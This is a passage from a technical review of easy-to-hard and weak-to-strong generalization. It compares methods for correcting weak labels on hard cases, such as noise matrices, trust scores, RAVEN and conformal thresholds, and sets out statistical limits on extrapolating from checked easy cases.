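| Hase and colleagues | Mostly human measures | Prompts, probes, light finetuning | Easy data nearly as good as hard |
| Sun and colleagues | Official levels | Reward models, reinforcement learning | Better choice among hard answers, few new hard problems solved |
| Ding and colleagues | People's or models' results | Supervised finetuning | Largest gains near the training difficulty |
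| Kordi and colleagues | Models' results | Supervised finetuning | The same, with losses far away |
| Li and colleagues | The teacher's failures | On-policy distillation | Difficulty hardly matters |
| Liao and Melero | An earlier version's mistakes | Supervised finetuning | Hard examples teach more |
| Mordig and colleagues | Structure of the problem | Both supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning usually carries over, finetuning sometimes hurts |

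Kordi and colleagues argue that human measures of difficulty explain much of the disagreement, because many questions that people consider easy are hard for models. This mismatch also makes the gap in difficulty between the easy and hard sets smaller for models than it appears. Suppose both kinds of difficulty follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.3. The hardest 30% of questions by the human measure are then, on average, only 0.7 standard deviations harder for models than the easiest 30%. The hardest and easiest tenths by the model measure are, on average, 3.5 standard deviations apart. An experiment that uses the human measure could therefore show excellent transfer where one that uses the model measure shows none, even if the models behave in the same way.

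But this can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also measured difficulty by the losses of smaller models, and still found that easy data worked well. Ding and colleagues scored the difficulty of contest problems by people's results, and found that gains were concentrated near the training difficulty.

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Suppose an untrained model gets 50% of hard questions right, and training on either easy or hard data raises that to 51%. SGR is then 100%, although training barely helped. Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of one point and call the transfer limited. They don't test a model on new questions from the bin it was trained on, so we can't calculate SGR from their results or tell how much better hard training data would have done.

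The training method probably matters most, because Mordig and colleagues got different results from supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on the same problems. Hase and colleagues changed the model little or not at all, so they were less likely to damage what it could already do, while Kordi and colleagues updated every parameter for five passes through a small bin. Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation train a model on its own attempts, which may keep it closer to its original behavior than training on someone else's solutions does. Reward models differ because they only have to recognize a good answer among those the generator can already produce.

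It also matters whether training teaches a skill or elicits one the model already has. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) finetuned models on labels the models had generated themselves, chosen to be consistent with one another. These models did as well as models trained on correct labels, both on a set of common misconceptions and on grade-school mathematics. If a model can do that well without outside labels, success with easy labels on similar tasks is little evidence of what those labels taught it. Elicitation would explain why difficulty mattered so little in Hase and colleagues' experiments, and perhaps in Li and colleagues'. It fits the glossary experiment less well, because there the model needed examples that made it adopt a new habit.

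An owner should ask whether the hard cases require the same skills as the easy ones. If the hard cases involve the same arithmetic with more steps, 950 clean easy labels may help a lot. But if they depend on a technical check that never applies to the easy cases, no number of easy labels will teach the model to use it.

The owner can also test the trained model on the 50 hard cases with trusted labels, as long as none of them were used in training. The weak labels are right on 30 of these. If the model gets 14 of the 20 mislabeled cases right and 4 of the other 30 wrong, it is right on 40, a gain of 20 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 4 to 36. That would be good evidence that the model is more accurate than the weak labeler on hard cases that checkers can settle.

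It would be much weaker evidence about the cases that checkers gave up on, and the published experiments have the same limitation. They all needed correct answers to score the hard test cases, so they cover only cases that are hard to answer but possible to verify. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions for which almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels, such as unsolved scientific questions.

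## Applying corrections fitted on easy cases to hard ones

Training only on clean labels for easy cases discards the weak labels on hard cases. Those labels are poor but still have some value. The alternative is to fit a correction on easy cases, where trusted labels are plentiful, and apply it to the weak labels on hard cases. The correction could be a noise matrix, a relabeling model, or a *trust score*, which estimates how likely each weak label is to be right.

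### Noise that varies with difficulty

In the running example, weak labels are wrong on 5% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. If the owner applied the error rate measured on easy cases to the 3,000 hard cases, they would expect 150 wrong labels, but there are 1,200, eight times as many.

A noise matrix has the same problem. Suppose again that the labels mark answers as right or wrong, and that 66% of easy answers and 26% of hard answers are right.

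| | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the weak labels mark as right | 96% | 62% |
| Wrong answers that the weak labels mark as wrong | 93% | 59% |
| Answers marked as right that are right | 96% | 35% |
| Answers marked as wrong that are wrong | 93% | 81% |

The first two rows are the noise matrix. It can remain valid when class proportions change, but here the error rates within each class change too. The weak labels mark 46% of hard answers as right. Correcting this figure with the easy-case matrix gives 43%, far from the true 26%.

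A relabeling model fitted on easy cases learns mostly to copy the weak labels, because they are right 95% of the time on those cases. Doing anything else can raise accuracy by at most five points, and the 950 easy trusted cases contain only about 48 weak-label mistakes to learn from. On hard cases, copying is right 60% of the time, whereas marking every answer as wrong would be right 74% of the time.

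The relabeling model can fail even if it finds a warning sign that works equally well on both kinds of case. Suppose that a broken citation is six times as common among answers with wrong weak labels as among those with right ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the weak label on such an answer is wrong is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 6}{0.05 \times 6 + 0.95} = 24\% \text{ (easy)}, \qquad \frac{0.40 \times 6}{0.40 \times 6 + 0.60} = 80\% \text{ (hard)}.$$

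A model fitted on easy cases learns to leave these labels alone, but on hard cases it should overturn them.

The owner could let the error rate vary with difficulty and extrapolate, but the estimate for hard cases then depends on the curve the owner assumes. Suppose there are five levels of difficulty, trusted labels cover only the two easiest, and weak labels are right on 97% of level 1 cases and 93% of level 2 cases. A straight line and a logistic curve, as in item response theory, both fit these two accuracies exactly, but the line predicts 81% accuracy at level 5 and the logistic curve predicts 48%.

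### Gold Loss Correction

Early corrections for neural networks used a single matrix for the whole pool. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) showed how to train with a matrix that is already known, for example by multiplying the loss by its inverse. *Gold Loss Correction*, the method in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, estimates the matrix from trusted labels:

1. Train a classifier to predict the weak labels.
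2. For each true class, average the classifier's predictions over the trusted cases in that class. This gives one row of the matrix $\hat C$.
3. Train a new model whose output $s$ is a probability for each true class. On pool cases, compare $\hat C^{\top} s$ with the weak label. On trusted cases, compare $s$ directly with the trusted label.

The new model can then predict true labels even though most of its training data has weak ones. In one test, a precursor to later work on weak-to-strong generalization, the weak labels came from briefly trained networks and were right on only 40% of the images in CIFAR-10. The correction lowered the final model's error rate from 25.9% to 19.2% when 10% of the images had trusted labels, but only from 28.3% to 26.9% when 1% did.

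The experiments used randomly drawn trusted images, which satisfied the method's assumption that trusted and untrusted cases come from the same distribution. A random trusted subset gives the right average matrix for the pool, but it overstates the noise on easy cases and understates it on hard ones. If the trusted subset is all easy, the matrix changes almost nothing, and the method is nearly the same as ordinary training on the weak labels. Training directly on the trusted cases can help with noise that varies from input to input, but the paper attributes most of the improvement to the matrix.

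### Trust Functions

A correction that examines each label separately might carry over to hard cases better than a single matrix. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small neural network to predict whether a weak teacher's answer is right. Its input is the teacher's *hidden state*, the list of numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. They take it from the teacher's last layer at the end of the answer, so it can reflect both the question and the teacher's reasoning.

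The small network learns from a source dataset with known answers. The teacher then answers the questions in an unlabeled target pool, and the network gives each answer a trust score between 0 and 1. A student model trains on the answers with the highest scores.

For mathematics, the source was MATH, a set of competition problems, and the target was the harder OMNI-MATH. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used three measures:

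- **Discrimination (AUC):** the chance that a right label gets a higher score than a wrong one. With Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher, it was 0.83 on OMNI-MATH.
- **Calibration error:** the average gap between the scores and the share of labels that are right. It was 0.11.
- **Purity:** the share of the kept labels that are right. It was 0.69.

So the network ranked labels fairly well, but nearly a third of those it kept were wrong. Larger teachers gave similar results, with purities of 0.68 and 0.73. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also break the kept labels down by the problems' difficulty ratings. For the smallest teacher, the figures work out as follows:

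| Difficulty rating | Problems in the pool | Labels kept | Kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 (71%) | 80% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 (31%) | 67% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 (9%) | 65% |
| 4 to 6 | 1,847 | 51 (3%) | 20% |

The hardest group contains two-thirds of the problems. The filter kept very few of this group's labels, and one in five of those was right. With the two larger teachers, that share was about 44%.

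A score can have a high overall AUC even if it is useless on hard cases. In the running example, a score that only separated easy cases from hard ones would have an AUC of 0.78, because most of the wrong labels are on hard cases. Among the hard cases, its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance. The 0.83 on OMNI-MATH covers all difficulty levels, so some of it probably reflects the difference between easy and hard problems.

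Students trained with GRPO on the selected answers still improved on AIME, a difficult high-school math competition. *Recovery* is the student's improvement as a share of the improvement from training on the same number of true labels. Recovery was 89 to 92% with filtered labels and 73 to 85% with unfiltered ones.

| Teacher | Student | Untrained | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | True labels |
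|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 27.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% | 28.4% |

Filtering added 2.4 points for the smaller student but less than one point for the larger one. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the filter, because the unfiltered sample drew more heavily on difficulty levels where the teacher was more accurate. But Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the true OMNI-MATH answers to decide how many labels to keep, which an owner without trusted labels for the target couldn't do.

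Transfer got much worse when the task format changed. A network trained on chess puzzles had an AUC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions. One trained on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, averaged 0.92 on five other multiple-choice tests. That average is probably inflated, because MMLU's auxiliary training set includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, where the AUC was almost 1. On the other two sources, SciQ and SocialIQA, the AUC was 0.85 and 0.76.

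### The filter's preference for easy examples

Because the filter favors easy examples, the students might have benefited from easier training data rather than from cleaner labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles, which have detailed difficulty ratings. They drew a random sample with the same mix of ratings as the filtered set but without its cleaner labels.

| Student | Random puzzles | Random, same difficulty mix as filtered | Filtered |
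|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 32.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 35.9% | 44.1% |

Easier puzzles account for most of the smallest student's gain and about a third of the next one's. They don't explain the gains of the two largest students, which did slightly worse on the easier random sample. The trust score must therefore do more than pick out easy puzzles, at least in chess, where the source and target puzzles came from the same collection. Nobody has shown that this holds when the source problems are easy and the target problems are hard.

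Some of the filter's apparent mistakes in chess were good moves that the puzzle's official answer didn't include. About 5% of the kept labels disagreed with the official answers, and replacing them with those answers made all four students slightly worse.

### Questions the student can already answer

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) predicts whether the strong student can answer a question correctly, rather than whether the weak label is right. If the predicted chance of a correct answer is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

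They trained this classifier on ARC, a set of school science questions with known answers, and then used it on three other datasets. With Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B, accuracy on each was about 2.5 points higher than with plain training on weak labels. On reading-comprehension questions from CosmosQA, for example, it rose from 81.4% to 83.9%.

The classifier's AUC shows how well it carried over:

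| Test questions | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CosmosQA (reading and common sense) | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Winogrande (common sense, harder) | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K (mathematics, harder) | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Lang and colleagues conclude that the classifier generalizes across tasks and difficulties. That is reasonable for the first three datasets, but on Winogrande the classifier lost much of its ability to rank questions, and on GSM8K it was no better than chance. Difficulty may not be the only reason, because GSM8K also requires arithmetic that science questions rarely involve. The accuracy gains come from the three datasets where the classifier generalized well. On questions like those in GSM8K, the method could train the student on its own confident mistakes.

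### Reweighting the supervisors

A supervisor can do well on familiar data but poorly on the data it has to label. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs degraded by 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise or blur. A strong student trained on those labels did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds.

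Their method, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one:

1. Train the weak models on the same source data with different random seeds.
2. Start training the student on cases where all of them agree, with equal weights.
3. Continue on all cases, alternately updating the student and the supervisors' weights so that the student's predictions and the weighted labels move closer together.

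The agreement stage is there because the student could otherwise lower its loss by favoring whichever supervisor happened to match its poor initial predictions. With three supervisors, the results on new data were:

| Images to label | Weak supervisor | Student, one supervisor | Student, RAVEN | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
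| Tissue slides, new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

On the satellite images, the ordinary student performed worse than its supervisor, while a student trained with RAVEN performed better than the supervisor. Averaging three supervisors equally gave more than half of RAVEN's improvement, and the learned weights and the agreement stage added the rest. Although training used no true labels, RAVEN usually gave the largest weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new data. It still closed only a small part of the gap to a student trained on true labels.

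RAVEN gives each supervisor one weight for the whole pool, so it can't weight a supervisor heavily on easy cases and lightly on hard ones. Jeon and colleagues also tried weights that varied by case, but these worked less well. In the running example, a majority vote of three equally good supervisors would be right on about 65% of hard cases if their mistakes were independent, compared with 60% for each supervisor alone, but no set of weights would help if they all made the same mistakes.

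### Rankings carry over better than probabilities

A ranking can remain correct when the probabilities attached to it are badly wrong. For a weak label with trust score $t$, the odds that it is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid t)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid t)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(t \mid \text{right})}{P(t \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

If right labels have the same distribution of scores on hard cases as on easy ones, and wrong labels do too, the last ratio stays the same and only the overall odds change. In the running example, the overall odds fall from 19 to 1 on easy cases to 1.5 to 1 on hard ones. This divides every label's odds by about 12.7, so their ranking doesn't change. But on hard cases, a label with a score of 0.99 is right only 89% of the time, and one with a score of 0.95 is right 60% of the time.

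A threshold for abstaining can fail when it is set on easy problems and used on harder ones. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) samples several solutions to each problem and has the model answer only if a weighted vote is decisive enough. It sets the threshold on GSM8K so that at most 10% of questions would get a wrong answer, then applies it to the harder MATH. The rate of wrong answers there was 26% for one model and 41% for another.

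For the first of these models, R1-Qwen-1.5B, the threshold let through nearly the same share of the wrong answers on both datasets, but MATH had 2.9 times as many wrong answers. The second, Gemma-4-E4B, made so few mistakes on GSM8K that almost any threshold met the target. The threshold chosen on GSM8K then let the model answer 99% of the MATH questions. Similarly, a relabeling model fitted on easy cases learns to copy the weak labels.

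A third model, Qwen3-1.7B, stayed within the limit at 7%, apparently because it was about equally accurate on both datasets. But the accuracies were similar partly because of a fault in how the software read the model's answers. Fixing the fault raised accuracy from 74% to 89% on GSM8K but only from 72% to 76% on MATH, and the 7% was measured before the fix.

Resetting the threshold with 25 labeled MATH questions controlled the error rate for all three models, although they answered fewer questions. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, likewise found that thresholds from easy questions were unsafe on harder ones, and that setting safe ones required examples of the target difficulty. Their method sets separate thresholds for groups such as difficulty levels. On ARC's harder questions, it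 kept two of three models within the error limit in every trial, but they answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions than with a single threshold.

How much the owner needs from the hard cases therefore depends on what the score is for.

| Use of the score | What has to hold on hard cases | Trusted labels needed there |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed number of the best labels | The ranking | None to run it, some to check it |
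| Keep labels up to a chosen error rate | The error rate above the threshold | Enough among the kept labels |
| Weight or relabel by probability | Calibrated probabilities | At least enough to estimate the overall error rate |
| Correct with a noise matrix | The error rates within each class | Some from every class |

The 50 hard cases with trusted labels are enough for a rough check of the ranking. With 30 right and 20 wrong weak labels, an AUC of 0.75 would have a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.88, which excludes the 0.5 expected by chance. These cases also give an overall error rate of 40%, plus or minus 14 points. Anywhere in that range, a label with a broken citation would have at least a two-thirds chance of being wrong, so it should be overturned.

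They are not enough to guarantee a clean set of labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose choosing the lowest threshold $\theta$ for which

$$\hat r(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n(\theta)}} \le \alpha,$$

where $n(\theta)$ is the number of trusted target cases above the threshold, $\hat r(\theta)$ is the share of them with wrong weak labels, $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable error rate and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. They tried this only on chess, with 3,000 labeled puzzles from the target collection and both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at 10%. The threshold kept 16% of the pool, and the error rate stayed below 10%. Allowing for the fact that they had compared thousands of thresholds would have left none that qualified.

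With the same settings, the formula requires at least 116 trusted cases above the threshold, even if all their weak labels are right. The exact binomial bound that Salem and colleagues use would require 22. If the owner's filter keeps half of the right labels on hard cases and a twentieth of the wrong ones, about 16 of the 50 trusted hard cases would be above the threshold. The owner would need about 70 trusted hard cases to expect 22 above it, and more to allow for a few wrong weak labels among those 22.

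## When no hard case has a trusted label

So far the owner has had 50 hard cases with trusted labels. Suppose instead that checkers gave trusted labels to 1,000 easy cases and none of the 3,000 hard ones. The weak labels are right on 950 of those 1,000, but the data contain no direct evidence of how often they are right on hard cases.

### Thin coverage and no coverage

The exact condition for overlap is

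$$P(S=1 \mid X=x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } P(x) > 0.$$

If overlap holds but hard cases have only a small chance of getting a trusted label, the weighted estimate of the weak labels' accuracy is imprecise. Its standard error was 2.1 points with trusted labels on 50 randomly chosen hard cases. With only one, it would be almost 15 points, though the estimate would still be right on average. If no hard case has a trusted label, there are no hard cases to weight.

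A trusted subset can also lack hard cases by bad luck. If there were 3,000 hard cases and each had a 1 in 3,000 chance of being checked, there would be a 37% chance that none was, but further rounds of checking would eventually supply some. Further rounds don't help if checkers can't settle any hard case. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call the first problem a stochastic violation and the second a deterministic one. They relate the first to whether a quantity can be estimated from a limited sample, and the second to whether it can be identified at all.

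According to *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023), overlap can in principle be tested, unlike the covariate shift assumption. But testing it is difficult when there are many features. If almost every input is unique, as with text, the owner has to decide which differences between inputs matter before checking whether a kind of case is missing.

### Why importance weighting understates the error

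Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, distinguish four situations by comparing the *supports* of the training and test distributions. A distribution's support is the set of cases that can occur under it. Their training data correspond to the trusted subset here, and their test distribution to the pool.

| Supports | Example | Importance weighting |
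|---|---|---|
| The same | Both contain easy and hard cases | Right on average |
| Trusted subset wider | It also contains an old kind of case that the pool lacks | Right on average |
| Pool wider | Only the pool contains hard cases | Understates the loss |
| Partial overlap | The trusted subset has easy and old cases, the pool easy and hard ones | Understates the loss |

A wider trusted subset makes the estimate somewhat less precise. Suppose half of the trusted cases are expected to be of the old kind, so the others get a weight of about 2. If 520 of 1,000 cases happen to be relevant instead of 500, the estimate is 4% too high. *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) removes this error by first dropping the irrelevant cases, then rescaling by the known chance that a case is relevant.

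The proof for a wider pool is short. Let $\ell(x)$ be the average loss on cases with input $x$. The loss on the pool is

$$R = \sum_{\text{covered}} P(x)\,\ell(x) + \sum_{\text{uncovered}} P(x)\,\ell(x).$$

Importance weighting averages only over trusted cases, so the identity behind the weights now gives

$$J = \sum_{\text{covered}} P(x)\,\ell(x).$$

$J$ leaves out the second sum. Fang and colleagues assume a loss that is always positive, such as cross-entropy, so $J$ is smaller than $R$ for every model. For the weak labels' error rate, $J$ is 0.7 × 5% = 3.5%, the omitted sum is 0.3 × 40% = 12%, and the true rate is their total, 15.5%.

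Each easy case gets a weight of 0.7, so the weights average 0.7 instead of 1. The missing 0.3 is the share of the pool made up of hard cases, which nobody checked. Rescaling the weights to average 1 hides this gap and gives an error rate of 5%, as if hard cases had the same error rate as easy ones.

A model trained on the incomplete loss may still perform well. Fang and colleagues placed two classes in four squares, with training data only from the two squares on the left. They tested importance weighting on two versions of this problem with the same training data. It worked well when the squares on the right had the same labels as their neighbors on the left, but did no better than guessing when the labels on the right were reversed.

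Their remedy, *generalized importance weighting*, estimates the two sums separately:

$$R = \alpha\,R_{\text{covered}} + (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{uncovered}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the covered share of the pool. It uses importance weights for the first part and labeled cases from the uncovered region for the second. A few such labels can help a lot. In one test, the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the training images showed only the digits 0 to 3. With two labeled images of each of the ten digits, the method generally did better than earlier ones. But an owner with no trusted hard labels can't calculate the second part.

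### Worst-case bounds

The owner can still work out which values are possible. The economist Charles Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts with what the data imply without any assumptions about the missing outcomes, and then adds assumptions one at a time. If $a$ is the weak labels' unknown accuracy on hard cases, their accuracy on the pool is

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3\,a,$$

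which runs from 66.5% when $a = 0$ to 96.5% when $a = 1$.

Even this range assumes that the checked easy cases are typical of easy cases. Without that assumption, the owner knows only that 950 weak labels are right and 50 are wrong, so the accuracy could be anywhere from 9.5% to 99.5%. Checking all 7,000 easy cases would remove the need for the assumption, and the range would again be 66.5% to 96.5%. Narrowing it further would require information about hard cases.

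The range is too wide to show whether at least 85% of the weak labels are right, which was the owner's condition for training on them. But it can sometimes settle which of two weak labelers is more accurate. Suppose a second weak labeler is right on 98% of easy cases and disagrees with the first on only 200 hard cases. Its higher accuracy on easy cases puts it 2.1 points ahead on the whole pool, and the 200 disagreements can reduce that lead by at most 2 points. The second labeler is therefore more accurate overall, whatever the true labels of the hard cases are.

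Narrowing the range requires assumptions about cases that nobody has checked. Stronger assumptions give stronger but less believable conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the *Law of Decreasing Credibility*.

### Impossibility results for domain adaptation

The owner also has the hard cases' inputs, and might hope that a clever algorithm could learn from those. In *domain adaptation*, a learner gets labeled cases from a source distribution and unlabeled cases from a target distribution, and has to produce a classifier that does well on the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions that might make this possible:

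- **Covariate shift**, as defined earlier.
- **Similar inputs:** wherever two classifiers of the chosen type disagree, the two distributions put nearly the same share of their cases. Call the largest difference $d$.
- **A good joint classifier:** some classifier $h$ of that type does well on both, so that $\lambda = \min_h\,[\text{err}_{\text{source}}(h) + \text{err}_{\text{target}}(h)]$ is small.

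Similar inputs and a good joint classifier are enough together. Up to a constant factor on $d$, every classifier of the chosen type satisfies

$$\text{err}_{\text{target}}(h) \le \text{err}_{\text{source}}(h) + \lambda + d,$$

so a learner can simply fit the source data. The impossibility results concern covariate shift combined with only one of the other two. Ben-David and colleagues proved that neither combination is enough, even with unlimited source labels and unlabeled target cases. For any algorithm, there is a way of labeling the target that satisfies the assumptions but gives the algorithm an error of at least 50%, with a probability of at least one half.

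The proof uses a source and a target that have no inputs in common. Two labelings can then agree on every source input and disagree on every target input. Both satisfy covariate shift, because no input occurs in both distributions. The learner gets the same data either way, so it produces the same classifier. That classifier is right under one labeling on exactly the target cases where it is wrong under the other, so its target error rates under the two labelings add up to 100%.

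This can happen even when the source and target inputs are similar. Suppose the inputs are closely spaced points on a line, with the odd-numbered points in the source and the even-numbered ones in the target. Any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each. If every source label is 0 and every target label is 1, a classifier that fits the source perfectly is wrong on nearly the whole target.

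Reweighting can also make things worse. In another example, inputs run from 0 to 1, and source labels are 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. All target inputs lie above 0.9. Without weights, a classifier that can only switch from 1 to 0 at a single point fits the source best by switching at 0.7, so it labels the whole target 0. With weights that favor source cases above 0.9, it labels the whole target 1. Either labeling could be completely right or completely wrong, and if the source and target points never coincide, both possibilities are consistent with covariate shift.

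The sufficient pair of assumptions is little help to the owner. If two classifiers of the chosen type disagree exactly on the hard cases, $d$ is at least 0.3, because hard cases make up 30% of the pool and none of the trusted subset. The guarantee is then no better than the worst-case range. The owner also can't measure $\lambda$, because it depends on the true labels of the hard cases.

The theorems are stated without weak labels, but the argument still applies when we have them, because a weak label of unknown accuracy is just another feature of the case. The two ways of labeling could be one where the weak labels are right on every hard case and one where they are wrong on all of them.

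Unlabeled cases can still help under stronger assumptions. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, describes settings in which unlabeled cases bring the number of source labels needed down to the usual amount, but the total number of cases needed, labeled and unlabeled, grows without limit as the number of possible inputs increases.

### Assuming that errors change smoothly with difficulty

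One way to narrow the worst-case range is to limit how fast the weak labels' accuracy can change. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, develop this for decision rules, such as a rule for choosing which news article to show, when the past data contain no examples of some of its choices. They assume that the average outcome $\mu$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. For an uncovered case $x$, this gives

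$$\mu(x) \ge \max_{j \text{ covered}}\,\big[\mu(x_j) - L\,d(x, x_j)\big],$$

where $d$ is now the distance between two cases, and there is a matching upper bound. Without a limit on $L$, the method gives Manski's worst-case range.

In the earlier example of five difficulty levels, weak labels are right on 97% of level 1 cases and 93% of level 2 cases. Suppose the easy cases are split evenly between those two levels, and the hard cases evenly between levels 3, 4 and 5, where the weak labels' true accuracies are 80%, 60% and 40%.

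| Largest change per level (points) | Accuracy on hard cases | Accuracy on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85% to 99% | 92.0% to 96.2% |
| 10 | 73% to 100% | 88.4% to 96.5% |
| 20 | 53% to 100% | 82.4% to 96.5% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 66.5% to 96.5% |

The first row uses the change between the two checked levels as its limit. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) proposes an assumption of this kind, that a function is no more extreme outside the observed region than inside it. Here the resulting range excludes the true accuracy of 84.5%, as does the range for a limit of 10. Only the ranges in the last two rows include the true accuracy. Trying several limits is a form of sensitivity analysis.

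Data from the covered region can show that a limit is too low, though this may take many labels. Khan and colleagues ran simulations on a yeast dataset with eight features scaled from 0 to 1. A limit of 2 was consistent with the fitted model in 99.5% of trials with 5,000 cases, but in only 11% of trials with 10,000. Passing this test provides no evidence about cases outside the covered region.

The assumption that accuracy changes smoothly with difficulty is most believable for cases only slightly harder than the ones people can check. It is less believable if the weak labeler and the checkers fail for the same reason, such as not understanding a particular theory. Accuracy could then drop sharply just where the trusted labels stop.

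The owner could also assume that accuracy never rises with difficulty. This caps accuracy at 93% on hard cases and 94.4% on the pool, but it doesn't raise the lower bound. The assumption may not hold for every kind of label. Zhou and colleagues found that most judges caught wrong answers about as well on hard problems as on easy ones.

### Assuming a shared structure

Easy and hard cases might share a few hidden factors. If the owner could learn from the easy cases how each factor affects the right answer, they would only need to find the mix of factors in the hard cases, and the weak labels might be good enough for that.

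*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of this kind. Trusted labels exist only for the source distribution, while weak labels exist for the target and, in some versions, also for the source. Each case has a hidden *concept*, and the right answer depends on the input and the concept in the same way in both distributions. The mix of concepts differs between the distributions, and the weak labeler's mistakes may differ too.

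For example, suppose the right answer to a question is 10 under one convention and 20 under another, and nobody recorded which convention applies. The first convention applies to 80% of source questions but only 10% of target questions. When the first convention applies, the weak labeler answers 8 on source questions and 8.5 on target questions. When the second applies, it answers 17 on source questions and 17.5 on target questions. The average right answer on target questions is 19.

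| Method | Average answer on the target |
|---|---|
| Trusted source labels alone | 12 |
| Weak target labels alone | 16.6 |
| Weak training, with equal weight on both | 14.3 |
| Label refinement | 18.2 |
| Deconvolution | 19 |

*Weak training* finetunes the strong model on weak labels while keeping it close to its original behavior. In this theory, the finetuned model's answers are a weighted average of the source answers and the weak answers. Both are too low here, so no weighting gives 19. If one were too high and the other too low, some weighting would give 19, but the owner wouldn't know which.

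*Label refinement* gives the strong model weakly labeled examples in its prompt, so that it can infer the concept and write a better answer. The 18.2 figure comes from assuming that the model infers the right convention 90% of the time. The second convention's share is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, instead of 90%. Producing more answers in the same way would not remove this error, but it shrinks quickly if the weak labeler's answers under different concepts are far apart.

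The *deconvolution* procedure separates the concepts before combining the data:

1. Find the groups in the source data. The right answers are 10 and 20, and the corresponding weak labels are 8 and 17.
2. Find the groups in the target's weak labels. They are 8.5, with 10% of the cases, and 17.5, with 90%.
3. Match each target group to the source group with the most similar weak labels.
4. Combine the source's right answers with the target's proportions, which gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.

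Somerstep and colleagues prove that this procedure is *consistent*, meaning that it approaches the right answer as both datasets grow. The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The inputs have the same distribution in the source and the target.
- The right answer, given the input and the concept, follows the same rule in both.
- The general form of each concept's answers is known, and different mixtures of concepts always produce different data.
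- The weak labeler's behavior under each concept changes less between source and target than it differs from its behavior under any other concept.
- The fitting method finds the true groups if it has enough data.

The first assumption describes easy and hard cases poorly, because their inputs differ. The second also requires the source to contain every concept that matters in the target. Suppose a third convention, under which the right answer is 35, applies only to some target questions, and the weak labeler answers 17.5 on those questions too. The procedure would take 20 as the right answer, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

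In a small experiment, Somerstep and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini to answer in a particular persona, using weaker models that had the right style but made factual errors. Training on the weak models' answers made GPT-4o-mini less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona. A simplified version of deconvolution, which grouped the strong model's own answers and trained it on the group closest to the weak labels, did well on both accuracy and persona. The task suited this method because the strong model could already produce the persona. They say the full deconvolution procedure may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

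Other theories are more favorable to the simpler methods. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) used an earlier model with more restrictive assumptions and proved that refinement overcomes the limitations of weak training. They also describe three theories from 2024 in which weak training alone produces substantial gains. All of these results assume some structure, and they note that the problem is intractable without any structure linking source and target.

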